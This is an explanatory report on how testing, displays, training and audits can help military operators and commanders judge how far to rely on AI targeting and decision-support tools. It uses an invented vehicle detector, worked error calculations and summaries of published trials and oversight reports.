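Lookout is an invented program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video. The half-page that testers give its operators might look like this.

*Lookout 3.2: reliability statement for operators, 1 November 2026*

The task is to mark armoured vehicles in daytime colour video. Brackets give 95 percent uncertainty ranges. The last column applies where one vehicle in 20 is armoured. If armoured vehicles are rarer in your area, a smaller share of the alarms is likely to be correct.

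| Conditions | Armoured vehicles found | False alarms on other vehicles | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, clear | 188 of 200: 94% (90–97) | 20 of 1,000: 2% (1–3) | About 7 in 10 |
| Town, clear | 150 of 200: 75% (69–80) | 80 of 1,000: 8% (6–10) | About 1 in 3 |
| Desert, haze or dust | 27 of 50: 54% (40–67) | 12 of 200: 6% (3–10) | Perhaps 1 in 3 |

- Trial with users: 24 analysts, clear weather, full shifts. They confirmed 92% of right alarms and rejected 62% of false ones. Beforehand they expected 8 in 10 town alarms to be right.
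- Known failures: Lookout misses most vehicles under netting (it found 6 of 30) and marks lorries carrying pipes as tanks. Its confidence scores are too high in towns.
- Not tested: night, snow, forest, decoys, damaged vehicles.
- Data: training images end in March 2026. Test video dates from June to August 2026.
- Expiry: any model update, or 30 April 2027 if that comes first. The test office that signed this statement will issue the next one.

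A commander needs something shorter, about a different quantity:

> Lookout marks possible armoured vehicles and an analyst reviews each one. In clear weather, where about one vehicle in 20 is armoured, roughly 6 in 7 of the vehicles that analysts confirm in open desert are armoured. In towns, only about half of the confirmed vehicles are armoured, so a strike there needs a second source before approval. Lookout also misses about one in four armoured vehicles in towns, so armour may be present even when Lookout marks nothing. Nobody has tested Lookout at night, in snow or forest, or against decoys. These figures do not cover the risk to nearby civilians. They expire when the supplier updates the model, or on 30 April 2027 at the latest.

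The two versions draw on the same tests. The operator has to decide about an alarm, while the commander sees only alarms that an analyst has confirmed. Of 1,000 alarms in towns, about 330 are right, and analysts confirm 304 of them. Analysts also confirm 254 of the 670 false alarms, so 304 of the 558 confirmed alarms are right, or 54 percent. This assumes that analysts reject false alarms equally well in towns and desert, which a real trial should check by reporting analysts' results for each separately.

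The operator's version lists the known failures because an operator can look for netting or a load of pipes. A commander usually can't, but can insist on a second source. The commander should still be able to get the full version on first request.

### The rules for testing AI

The Pentagon has detailed rules for testing AI, but the main ones leave out language models. Manual 5000.101, in force since December 2024, focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, such as image detectors. It requires programmes to supply "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits, and to plan for monitoring after release. It explicitly excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

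The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion document, covers tests during development. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are unpredictable and they are revised often, so testers struggle to generalise from any one test. The guidebook recommends involving testers early and lists calibrated trust as something to test. It leaves generative AI to later releases. It is also more advice than law. CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, explains that Pentagon manuals set out requirements, while guidebooks describe how to meet them.

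The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no replacement for this guidance up to its latest entry, in April 2026. General rules for testing software still apply, but neither document gives a specific procedure for testing the language models inside Maven.

The omission matters more as the software takes on more tasks. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for such agents. For example, testers assume that the unit will use the same system they tested. But an agent that remembers earlier work changes from week to week even if nobody updates it, and it may choose new sources or tools after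 the test.

Richard and colleagues think that test evidence can support narrow claims about a system if the methods mature, but not a broad claim that the system is reliable. A narrow claim might be that the agent, using three named databases, cannot issue an order without a person's approval. For anything testers cannot establish, Richard and colleagues want a named owner for the remaining risk and conditions under which the system's approval for use expires.

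Three other sets of rules bear on decision support. All date from 2023 to 2025, and later orders may have amended them.

- Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and realistic testing. It reaches some decision support, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that identify and prioritise targets for an operator. A separate planning platform is harder to fit into that definition.
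- The UK's JSP 936, from November 2024, covers AI across defence, including tools that are not part of a weapon. It assigns responsibility for AI risks to named senior officers.
- In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, covers civilian agencies. It calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, as a benefits score might be. Agencies must test such tools before use, assess their impact, train the staff and offer people a way to appeal. National security systems are exempt.

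The duty to test before use may therefore be clearer for a caseworker's benefits software than for a language model that summarises intelligence for a targeting cell.

### Who does the checking

Rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the Pentagon's work on "responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The chief digital and AI office (now the Super Intelligence Office) leads this work, while the armed services and defence agencies do most of it.

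*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that that office had filled three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts as of February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each of the three staff. They don't test every tool themselves, so the ratio overstates their workload, but it gives an idea of how closely they could follow the services' use of AI. Some posts may have been filled since.

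The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO report. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Staff from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped solve problems they ran into during those months. GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address its staffing needs, and the department agreed.

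GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents knew of no requirements for their project that matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output. These counts come from ten selected projects and can't be generalized to all 378. Still, a project team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its tool can't promise to warn users when the tool gets worse.

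The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued Manual 5000.101, independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which summarises a GAO report of June 2026. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025. The office also lost two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies.

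The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. But there are now about 3.8 programmes per post, up from 2.1, and the office has also lost its contractors. GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

### When the vendor controls the model

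Even a well-staffed test office can examine only what the contract allows. Manual 5000.101 tells test organisations to seek access to the developer's training data, the trained model and the methods used to build it. A company that sells access to a language model may refuse all of that, in which case testers can only send the model questions and read the answers.

Testers who can't inspect a vendor's model can still measure its error rate by asking it a thousand representative questions with known answers. But they have much less reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. They can't tell whether the model saw the test questions during training, so good answers may reflect memory. If it fails, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a weakness in the model or the vendor's hidden instructions or filters. They may not see the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues found informative,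 and the vendor may change the model after the test.

Testing can also leak the held-back questions, because a vendor could in principle keep any that testers send to its servers. Testers could then no longer rely on those questions as an independent test. Running the model on government servers with the vendor's logging turned off avoids this, if the contract allows it.

The civilian memorandum allows an agency that lacks access to the model to query the service and observe the outputs instead, or to give its test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second option is much weaker because the vendor would be evaluating its own product.

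Agencies have the most leverage over testing and reporting before they sign a contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and recommends that they collect and apply lessons from earlier purchases. They could start with contract terms on test access and notice of model changes.

### Certify first or field first?

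Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), where Plummer works, proposes in a 2026 paper that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. A standard model card would list the assessments performed, the training data, the known failures and the appropriate uses. ARI argues that brittleness and opacity come from a system's design, so operators can't fix them later. Once a tool is in service, units depend on it and the programme has defenders.

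Hegseth argued the opposite in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January still includes testing, through a competition to "iteratively discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting with AI, but it treats delay as a danger. A force that waits a year for a certificate spends that year using something worse, and its soldiers and nearby civilians suffer for it.

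Whether a unit should test a new tool before using it depends partly on how long the test takes. Suppose an old tool makes 100 errors a month. A new one will probably make 60, but there is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw and will make 300. A test would always find the flaw if there were one, and the unit would then keep the old tool.

| Choice | Expected errors over 12 months |
|---|---|
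| Keep the old tool | 1,200 |
| Field the new tool at once | 1,008 |
| Test for one month first | 804 |
| Test for eight months first | 1,056 |

In this invented example, testing reduces expected errors if it takes less than about six and a half months. But if users would notice the flaw after three months and go back to the old tool, fielding the new one immediately leads to only 828 expected errors, and a test has to finish within about seven weeks to do better. Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest for tools whose mistakes quickly become obvious, such as route-planning software, and much weaker for target identification, where a mistake may never be discovered. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although misidentifying a school as a target would be far worse than most.

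If tests were faster, there would be less reason to skip them. CNAS suggests changing test-safety policies, which the services wrote largely for crewed systems, to suit equipment whose failure poses a different risk to human life. In a separate report on weapons testing, GAO recommended involving testers in planning the purchase of a system, testing in repeated rounds and consulting users throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

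ARI describes modern machine-learning systems as uninterpretable, yet its list of standards includes a requirement that they demonstrate explainability before purchase. Applied strictly, that requirement would rule out most of the useful tools along with the bad ones. A certificate limited to a task, a model version and a set of tested conditions would be easier to earn and more informative to a unit. However, an independent test office that had 45 people at the last count would have to renew it often.

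## Displays and training that help users judge when to rely on a tool

An operator can learn from a test report that a third of a detector's alarms in towns are right, but not which ones. To judge a particular alarm, the operator depends on the tool's display and on training. These should help people recognise when the tool is right, not just make them more sceptical of it. Trials that measure only how much people trust a tool cannot show whether they have become better at this.

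### Confidence scores

A confidence score should let an operator accept a label marked 95 percent and check one marked 60 percent. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, and those from the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program were not. Developers can often correct poorly calibrated scores by comparing them with results on test cases.

Correcting a tool's stated probabilities may not change what people do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed 150 online participants 20 rain forecasts each and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. A second experiment used loan applications. For the rain forecasts, the correction cut the average mismatch between stated probability and outcome from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. Participants did not report more trust in the corrected model, and the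 correction alone did not bring their decisions closer to the model's forecasts. But only 30 people saw each version, so the trial could easily have missed the effect of a change this small. Correcting a tool as overconfident as the Air Force's might give a different result.

Decisions followed the forecasts more closely when Nizri and colleagues also adjusted the displayed probabilities for prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people who see "90 percent" act as though it meant 80, the display shows 90 when the real figure is 80. The inflated figure may be harmless when someone is planning a picnic, but an analyst in a headquarters might multiply it by other figures or put it in a report.

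Results from other trials differ on how much people use these scores. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer.

Letting operators adjust the display, for example by choosing the score at which an alert appears, could lead them to trust its alerts too much. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes research in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow it, whether or not it was accurate.

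### Warnings about unfamiliar cases and known limits

Confidence scores are least dependable on inputs unlike the training data, so some designers add a second score for familiarity. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes a familiarity score from 0 to 100, set so that 95 percent of familiar examples score at least 90. A detector trained on desert images might show 98 percent confidence that a shape in the snow is a tank but a familiarity score of only 11, so the operator would know to distrust the confidence score. People may need this warning, since *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports a finding by Chiang and Yin that people relied on a model more in unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse.

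*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing a model's limits helps lay users. The researchers showed 418 people in Britain 15 images of skin lesions, each with the AI's melanoma score, a familiarity score and a map of the pixels that influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, while three others saw confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, but did not have to decide whether to act on it.

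The examples made little difference, whether or not the AI was confident in them. Only the warning about limits had a reliable effect on calibration. It affected ratings of individual predictions on some measures, but not trust in the system as a whole. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

Ventura and colleagues think participants noticed how good the predictions were, because the set of images a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the AI performed better on some sets than on others. Someone who answered "70 percent" every time would have been nearly right about one set and far off on another. The set explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the trust ratings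 themselves.

### Tools that sometimes decline to answer

A tool can also withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat nine written cases of acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. They treated the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw every AI prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of doubtful predictions, about 89 percent of which were wrong. The table covers decisions about the conditions with doubtful predictions.

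| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed conditions. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although each had ticked a box confirming that it was not. An analyst who made the same mistake would overlook a launcher because the software had not marked it. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A tool in the field would have to estimate which of its outputs were wrong, so it would probably do worse.

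People who are confident in their own skills might be more willing to accept an AI's advice if it sometimes offers none. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions. For some participants, the AI offered no advice on two of the first six. Everyone received advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 53 percent of those who had sometimes gone without advice switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, compared with 38 percent of those who had received advice every time. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

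The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment cannot show whether people became better at spotting errors. An exploratory analysis suggests that the self-rated experts did make better decisions. But the comparison group differed in more than the amount of advice. On two questions, the AI recommended a different option even to people who had already chosen a good one. This may have irritated confident participants more than the amount of advice did.

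### Explanations

An explanation should help users notice bad reasoning, such as when a detector mistakes a shadow for a gun barrel. Trials have mostly been disappointing. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident after reading the AI's explanation but not more accurate. They were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing only the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also reading the explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, so many would probably have done better by following it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations of the AI's verdict or its uncertainty did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

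Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to people checking when the effort seems worthwhile. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12 percent. For a targeting tool, these results favour a link to the dated image and the database record over a paragraph of reasoning, especially since longer explanations in trials by Steyvers and colleagues raised people's confidence without improving their judgement.

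### Asking for the user's judgement first

Requiring operators to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's prevents them from using its answer as their starting point. Researchers call this and similar designs cognitive forcing because they make people stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance and worked better, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

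The designs also made people rely less on correct advice. As a result, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance*, participants did not do significantly better than people who had no AI. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *AI Watchdog* cites another trial, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

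Gentler designs have had similar problems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and made numerical estimates. Researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignoring it when they should have listened.

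The designs that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones users find most frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). An analyst who has to enter a judgement before seeing the AI's answer 200 times in a shift may soon type anything to reveal it. Asking for a first judgement makes more sense for a few important decisions than for every label.

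### Required checks against an independent source

A second source can supply information that the tool lacks. Suppose an alarm has a one in three chance of being right. A second source confirms 90 percent of real targets and wrongly confirms 10 percent of harmless objects. If its errors are independent of the detector's, confirmation raises the chance that the target is real to:

(1/3 × 0.90) ÷ (1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.10) = 82 percent

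If the second source merely repeats the detector's output, it confirms every alarm and the chance stays at 33 percent. A rule that requires two sources should therefore specify where each one got its information.

The closest experimental evidence concerns optional checks. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large trial in which source citations in a language model's answers were associated with less over-reliance, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Access to family records may also have helped child-welfare workers in Allegheny County resist wrong scores. Neither study tested a compulsory check, which people may learn to do without thinking. *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?*, a psychiatrist's argument in Psychiatric Times, cites reports that clinicians required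 to use risk scores were clicking through warnings reflexively within 30 days.

Entering a fact, such as the date of the latest image, would be harder for a reviewer to do reflexively than ticking "verified". The fact also has to be one that could reveal an error. People reviewed the Minab school building several times without correcting its entry in the target database.

### Software that signals when to rely on the AI

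Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a separate algorithm to advise people when to follow an AI. A contextual bandit learns which choice pays off in which situation, much as a gambler might learn which slot machine to play at which time of day. Theirs works in four steps:

1. It receives the facts of the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the decision they are about to make.
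2. It estimates which answer will earn the highest reward.
3. It marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust, depending on whether it matches that estimate.
4. It learns what reward the chosen answer earned and updates its estimates.

Henrique and Santos measure poor calibration by the reward that a team loses:

trust calibration distance = reward from the best possible decisions − reward from the actual decisions

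This really measures performance, because a person and an AI who are both wrong will lose reward even if each trusts the other exactly as much as they should.

The researchers ran three algorithms on records from earlier experiments about dating, bail and bowel examinations, and reported 10 to 38 percent more reward. Judging by the published scores for the medical data, doctors using AI were right in about 85 percent of diagnoses, the best algorithm in about 96 percent, and the worst in 75 percent. A different algorithm did best on each dataset, but a hospital or headquarters would have to choose one before seeing the results.

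The bail result is also less impressive than it looks. The best algorithm earned the same total, a multiple of 100 points, in all 100 runs, even though the researchers shuffled the cases each time. Giving every defendant the same extreme answer, such as zero risk of breaking the terms of release, would produce this result. If the algorithm did this, it did not help users tell one case from another.

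No users saw the signal in these tests, so the tests cannot show whether it would improve decisions. The method also assumes that the algorithm gets prompt, accurate feedback on how each decision turned out. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that it often doesn't, and such feedback is especially unlikely in targeting.

### Practice with known failures and immediate feedback

Users can learn to correct for a misleading tool if they find out when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched moving dots and saw an AI's guess about which colour was more numerous, along with its confidence. They had to judge whether the guess was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help them. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether they had judged correctly and saw their score.

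When the AI was overconfident, participants learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. They accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end. When higher confidence meant the AI was *less* likely to be right, 44 percent of participants never learned to use the AI's confidence score well, compared with under 15 percent in each of the other conditions.

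The experiment is good evidence that people can learn quickly from experience with feedback, since the median session took about nine minutes. But everyone received feedback, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of feedback. The task was also unusually easy to learn. The AI's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones so clearly that an ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of them correctly. A detector whose confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap more would take longer to learn.

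Military exercises could use the same method with recorded cases. Analysts would estimate the chance that each label is right, then see the answer and receive a score. Known failures, such as vehicles under netting, should appear often enough for analysts to recognise them, but alongside correct labels that look similar. An exercise containing only failures would teach analysts to reject every label. Instructors should finish with a run in which errors are as rare as in the field, so that analysts do not overestimate the error rate.

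Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers should initially think of themselves as "handlers" of opaque systems, like dog handlers, because lists of dos and don'ts cannot prepare them for lethal decisions. The comparison is useful because it emphasises familiarity with a particular system, but a software update can change a model drastically overnight, which does not happen with a dog.

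### Refresher training after updates

Even an update that improves an AI can make users' old habits harmful. For the overconfident AI in *Learning to Trust*, the best rule is to reject answers with less than about 75 percent confidence, which still accepts 96 percent of the right ones. If an update gave the AI the confidence scores from the experiment's standard condition, the same rule would accept only 42 percent of the right answers. Users would need to learn a new threshold of about 50 percent.

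A short scored exercise after each major update would reveal such habits and let people practise until they adjusted. It should include cases where the new model behaves differently from the old one, which testers can find by running both on the same inputs. Release notes alone may achieve much less. No trial of such refresher training appears to have been published.

### Does education about AI help?

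Teaching people about bias in general has had mixed results outside AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training on bias, and another study in which similar training did not help medical students. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment on police investigations with 293 participants, in which brief instructions to focus on the evidence and try to disprove one's own beliefs did not make judgements of guilt more accurate. An hour's lecture on automation bias may therefore change little, though longer training might do better.

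Studies of AI users often compare groups that already differ, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training or experience. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, when the AI withheld predictions, the rate of missed conditions rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 among the others. But the experienced group was also older and had higher proportions of men and physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance. The West Point cadets likewise differed from the public in more than their education. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend training along with better design and processes, but their comparison of Army and Navy air-defence crews cannot separate the effect of training from those of equipment and mission.

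Frequent use of AI does not seem to be enough to teach people when to rely on it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who used AI at least weekly over-relied on it about 30 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for monthly users. Their rates of under-reliance were also similar, at 44 and 41 percent. To find out whether a training course improves calibration, researchers would have to assign people to it at random, then test everyone on new cases with known answers. A second test some months later would show whether any benefit lasts.

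### Training commanders who never use the tool

Commanders need practice with the summaries they receive. An instructor could give them 20 past cases described as "validated target" and ask how many were right, then reveal the answers and show which facts had come from software. Commanders could also practise asking when somebody last checked a record and whether two sources were independent. Their scores would measure their expectation gap, which may be quite different from their analysts' gap.

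Current proposals are more general. A RAND report proposes using a series of certificates to build AI skills and update military education, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*. This could reach officers who will never operate the software, but a certificate in how neural networks work would not show that they can interpret an error rate. Tucker reports that the Air Force's plans for AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions for leaders as well as operators. There seems to be no published trial of training to correct commanders' expectations of a tool.

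### When there is no time to check

The main objection to these measures is that they slow people down. A missile-defence crew that stops to write down its own judgement before seeing the AI's could be killed in the meantime. Wood considers military decisions the hardest case because time is usually short and soldiers often cannot get outside help. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports experts' warnings about fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight.

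A check is worth the delay if:

chance the tool is wrong × chance the check catches the error × harm the error would do > harm from the delay

If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and a check catches 80 percent of errors, checking makes sense when an error would do more than 25 times as much harm as the delay. Waiting may do too much harm during a missile attack, but a half-hour delay does almost none when the target is a building on a list drawn up months earlier.

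The usual reply to the objection is that staff can focus their checks on the labels most likely to be wrong. Suppose an analyst has 200 labels and time to check 40. If 160 are for familiar cases and 95 percent right, and 40 are for unfamiliar cases and 70 percent right, there are 20 errors in all. A random check of 40 labels would include about four of those errors, while checking the 40 unfamiliar cases would include 12. This takes no more time, but it depends on software or a person identifying the unfamiliar cases correctly.

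Some proposals would also reduce the AI's authority as conditions become less certain. Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulated this in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, over an hour of planning a strike on an air-defence network. During the first 30 minutes, the AI's authority rose cautiously as the simulated planner and the AI learned from each other. Then trust collapsed too quickly for the safeguards to reduce that authority gradually, and it fell abruptly. No people took part, and the researchers chose the starting values, so the simulation only illustrates a possible problem. Still, a unit that plans to stop using a tool in unfamiliar conditions needs to practise working without it.

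Familiar cases can need checking too. Eight of the 20 errors in the example are in familiar cases, and an outdated record of an ordinary-looking building might trigger no warning. A building's current use therefore deserves a check before a planned strike, even when the software reports high confidence and a familiar image.

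## Checking expectations against results after a tool is in use

Test results and training describe a tool as it was before a unit began to use it. The weather, the enemy, the software and people's habits then change. To find out whether its expectations are still accurate, the unit has to keep comparing them with the tool's actual results, which it can do with ordinary survey and sampling methods.

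### A repeating audit

Each round has five steps:

1. Operators, staff officers, legal advisers and approving authorities privately estimate how many of every 100 outputs will be right over the coming month. They give a separate figure for each task and condition, such as vehicle labels in towns.
2. At the end of the month, someone outside the unit picks outputs at random from everything the tool produced, including those that operators rejected.
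3. Reviewers work out what was really there, using evidence that came from neither the tool nor its databases. They do this without seeing the tool's label, and a clerk then compares the two.
4. The auditor subtracts the measured rate from each group's estimate.
5. Every level gets the results for all the groups, and the unit changes its training, the tool's permissions or the tool itself.

The estimates need to be private because few sergeants will contradict a colonel's figure. The auditor should also report how much the estimates vary. If half of a group says 60 percent and the other half says 96, the average is 78, which could match the tool's record even though nobody's estimate is close to it.

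Suppose operators expect 90 percent of a tool's vehicle labels to be correct, and approving authorities expect 95 percent. In a sample of 200 labels, 156 are correct, or 78 percent, with a 95 percent uncertainty range of about 72 to 83 percent. The expectation gap is 12 points for operators and 17 for approving authorities. Both groups expect too much, even if the true rate is at the top of the range.

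Splitting the same 200 labels by condition gives a different picture:

| Conditions | Labels that were right | Uncertainty range | Gap for someone who expects 90% everywhere | Gap for someone who expects 78% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 126 of 140 (90%) | 84–94% | 0 | −12 |
| Towns | 30 of 60 (50%) | 38–62% | +40 | +28 |
| All | 156 of 200 (78%) | 72–83% | +12 | 0 |

The operators misjudged the tool only in towns; their expectations for open country were right. If the unit told everyone that the tool is 78 percent reliable, the average gap would disappear, but people would still expect far too much in towns, where a wrong label is most likely to endanger civilians. They would also begin to doubt correct labels in open country.

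An auditor who cares most about towns can sample more labels there. With 100 labels from each setting and the same rates, the range for towns narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. The auditor then has to weight the two rates by the real mix of work, which is 70 percent open country, so the overall figure is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 percent.

The right response also differs by condition. In open country, no change is needed. In towns, training would teach operators that the tool is no better than a coin toss but would not make it more accurate, so the unit should also restrict or retrain the tool. If the tool had been right 95 percent of the time in towns and operators had expected 70 percent, restricting it would have made things worse, and practice with feedback would have been a better remedy.

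### Rejected outputs

When an operator rejects a label, usually nobody looks at that spot again. Suppose the operators had handled the 200 sampled labels like this:

| | Label was right | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepted it | 144 | 16 |
| Operator rejected it | 12 | 28 |

A unit that follows up only accepted labels would find that 144 of 160, or 90 percent, were right. Its operators' estimate of 90 percent would appear to match the results exactly, and nobody would learn of the 12 real targets they had dismissed. Approving authorities who see only accepted labels need that 90 percent figure, but it does not measure the reliability of the tool alone.

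A random audit of rejected outputs can recover much of the missing information. Suppose a unit rejects 3,000 labels in a month, sends a drone or orders a new satellite image for 100 of them, and finds eight real targets. It has probably dismissed about 240 real targets that month, though the number could be from about 120 to 450. The 100 have to be chosen at random, because operators would tend to recheck the rejections they already doubted. The audit also uses 100 surveillance tasks on places that analysts thought were harmless, which a commander short of drones may resent.

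Reviewers will be unable to settle some cases. If they confirm 130 of 200 labels, refute 30 and leave 40 unresolved, dropping the 40 gives an accuracy rate of 81 percent. The true rate for the sample could be from 65 to 85 percent, and the auditor should report that range, especially since the unresolved cases are probably the harder ones.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester already knows the answer. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A targeting cell could mix recorded scenes into an analyst's queue, including some with correct labels that look doubtful, and count how many of those labels the analyst wrongly rejects. It could also plant records of barracks that have since become clinics. The software must remove every planted case before it can be passed on from the analyst, since a fictional target in a live system could lead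 to a real strike. Planted cases also test people and software only on situations the testers thought of.

### Damage assessments and secrecy

The force that carries out a strike often judges whether the strike succeeded. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The military's records may count the detection as a success. An independent assessor might agree that Maven found a vehicle but disagree with the military about who was in it.

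A partial remedy is to have people who neither proposed nor approved the strikes assess a random sample of them, using evidence from residents, journalists and groups that record casualties. These sources may have interests of their own and rarely see the drone footage, so their accounts need checking too.

Secrecy can also keep outsiders from calculating an error rate, which requires counts of both uses and errors. Shabibi reports that the number of US strikes aided by Maven's algorithms since December 2017 is still classified. The investigation found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But outsiders do not know which strikes used Maven, so they cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in the campaign.

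Secrecy also delays lessons. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the Minab school had been struck. The head of Central Command said on 19 May that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026), but the Pentagon has still not published it.

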